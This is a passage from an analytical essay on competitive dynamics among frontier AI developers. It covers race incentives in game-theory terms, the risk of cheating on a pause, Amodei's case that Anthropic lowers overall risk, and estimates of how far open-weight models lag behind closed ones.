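The prediction can also help cause the race it describes. Suppose two developers each value the outcomes at 10 if both wait, 8 for racing while the other waits, 3 if both race, and 0 for waiting while the other races. Waiting is better for a developer who thinks the other has more than a 60% chance of waiting. If each puts that chance at 50%, both race, and each then takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. Both would have preferred that both wait, and credible evidence of each other's plans could have stopped them from racing.

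An agreement needs inspections and penalties, not just reassurance, if each side would rather race whatever the other does. Bostrom warns that an international pause could create this kind of prisoner's dilemma, with some members cheating in secret. He adds that campaigning for a pause might intensify the race by drawing governments' attention to AI's importance.

A leader can also speed up its competitors directly. They learn from its published research, hire its staff, and see from its products which approaches work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he thinks Anthropic can lower the total risk by setting an example. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in these practices.

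This is Amodei's account of his own company, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's marginal risk is negative. GovAI provides some independent support, reporting that 11 other companies adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, although government pressure may also have contributed. An estimate of Anthropic's whole effect would have to weigh such improvements against how much the company has sped up the field.

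Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants laws that slow development in democratic countries, and coordination with China while controls on chip exports continue. A government can do much more than a company to change its baseline by influencing competitors, since export controls might delay a foreign competitor for longer and a treaty might persuade it to stop.

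The best available evidence on replacement is how far competitors lag. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimated the lead at "only several months". If so, one developer that keeps its model closed can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only briefly. Even a short delay helps if defenders use it to repair software or stockpile vaccines.

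These estimates describe how far competitors lag while the leaders are racing, and the lag may be different if a leader stopped. A follower that copies each new method six months after the leader might take two years to invent the next one itself. The estimates may also be too short because companies keep some of their strongest models private. They may be misleading, too, because benchmark scores don't measure the ability to cause a catastrophe.

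Longer delays at leading companies would provide better evidence. If followers kept to their old pace after a leader held back for a year, the replacement argument would look strong. If they slowed down too, that would suggest the leader had been speeding up their progress. Researchers would need several such cases, because a chip shortage or a new law could slow everyone at once. They would also need to see competitors' unreleased models and training plans, which independent evaluators working inside the companies might be able to check.
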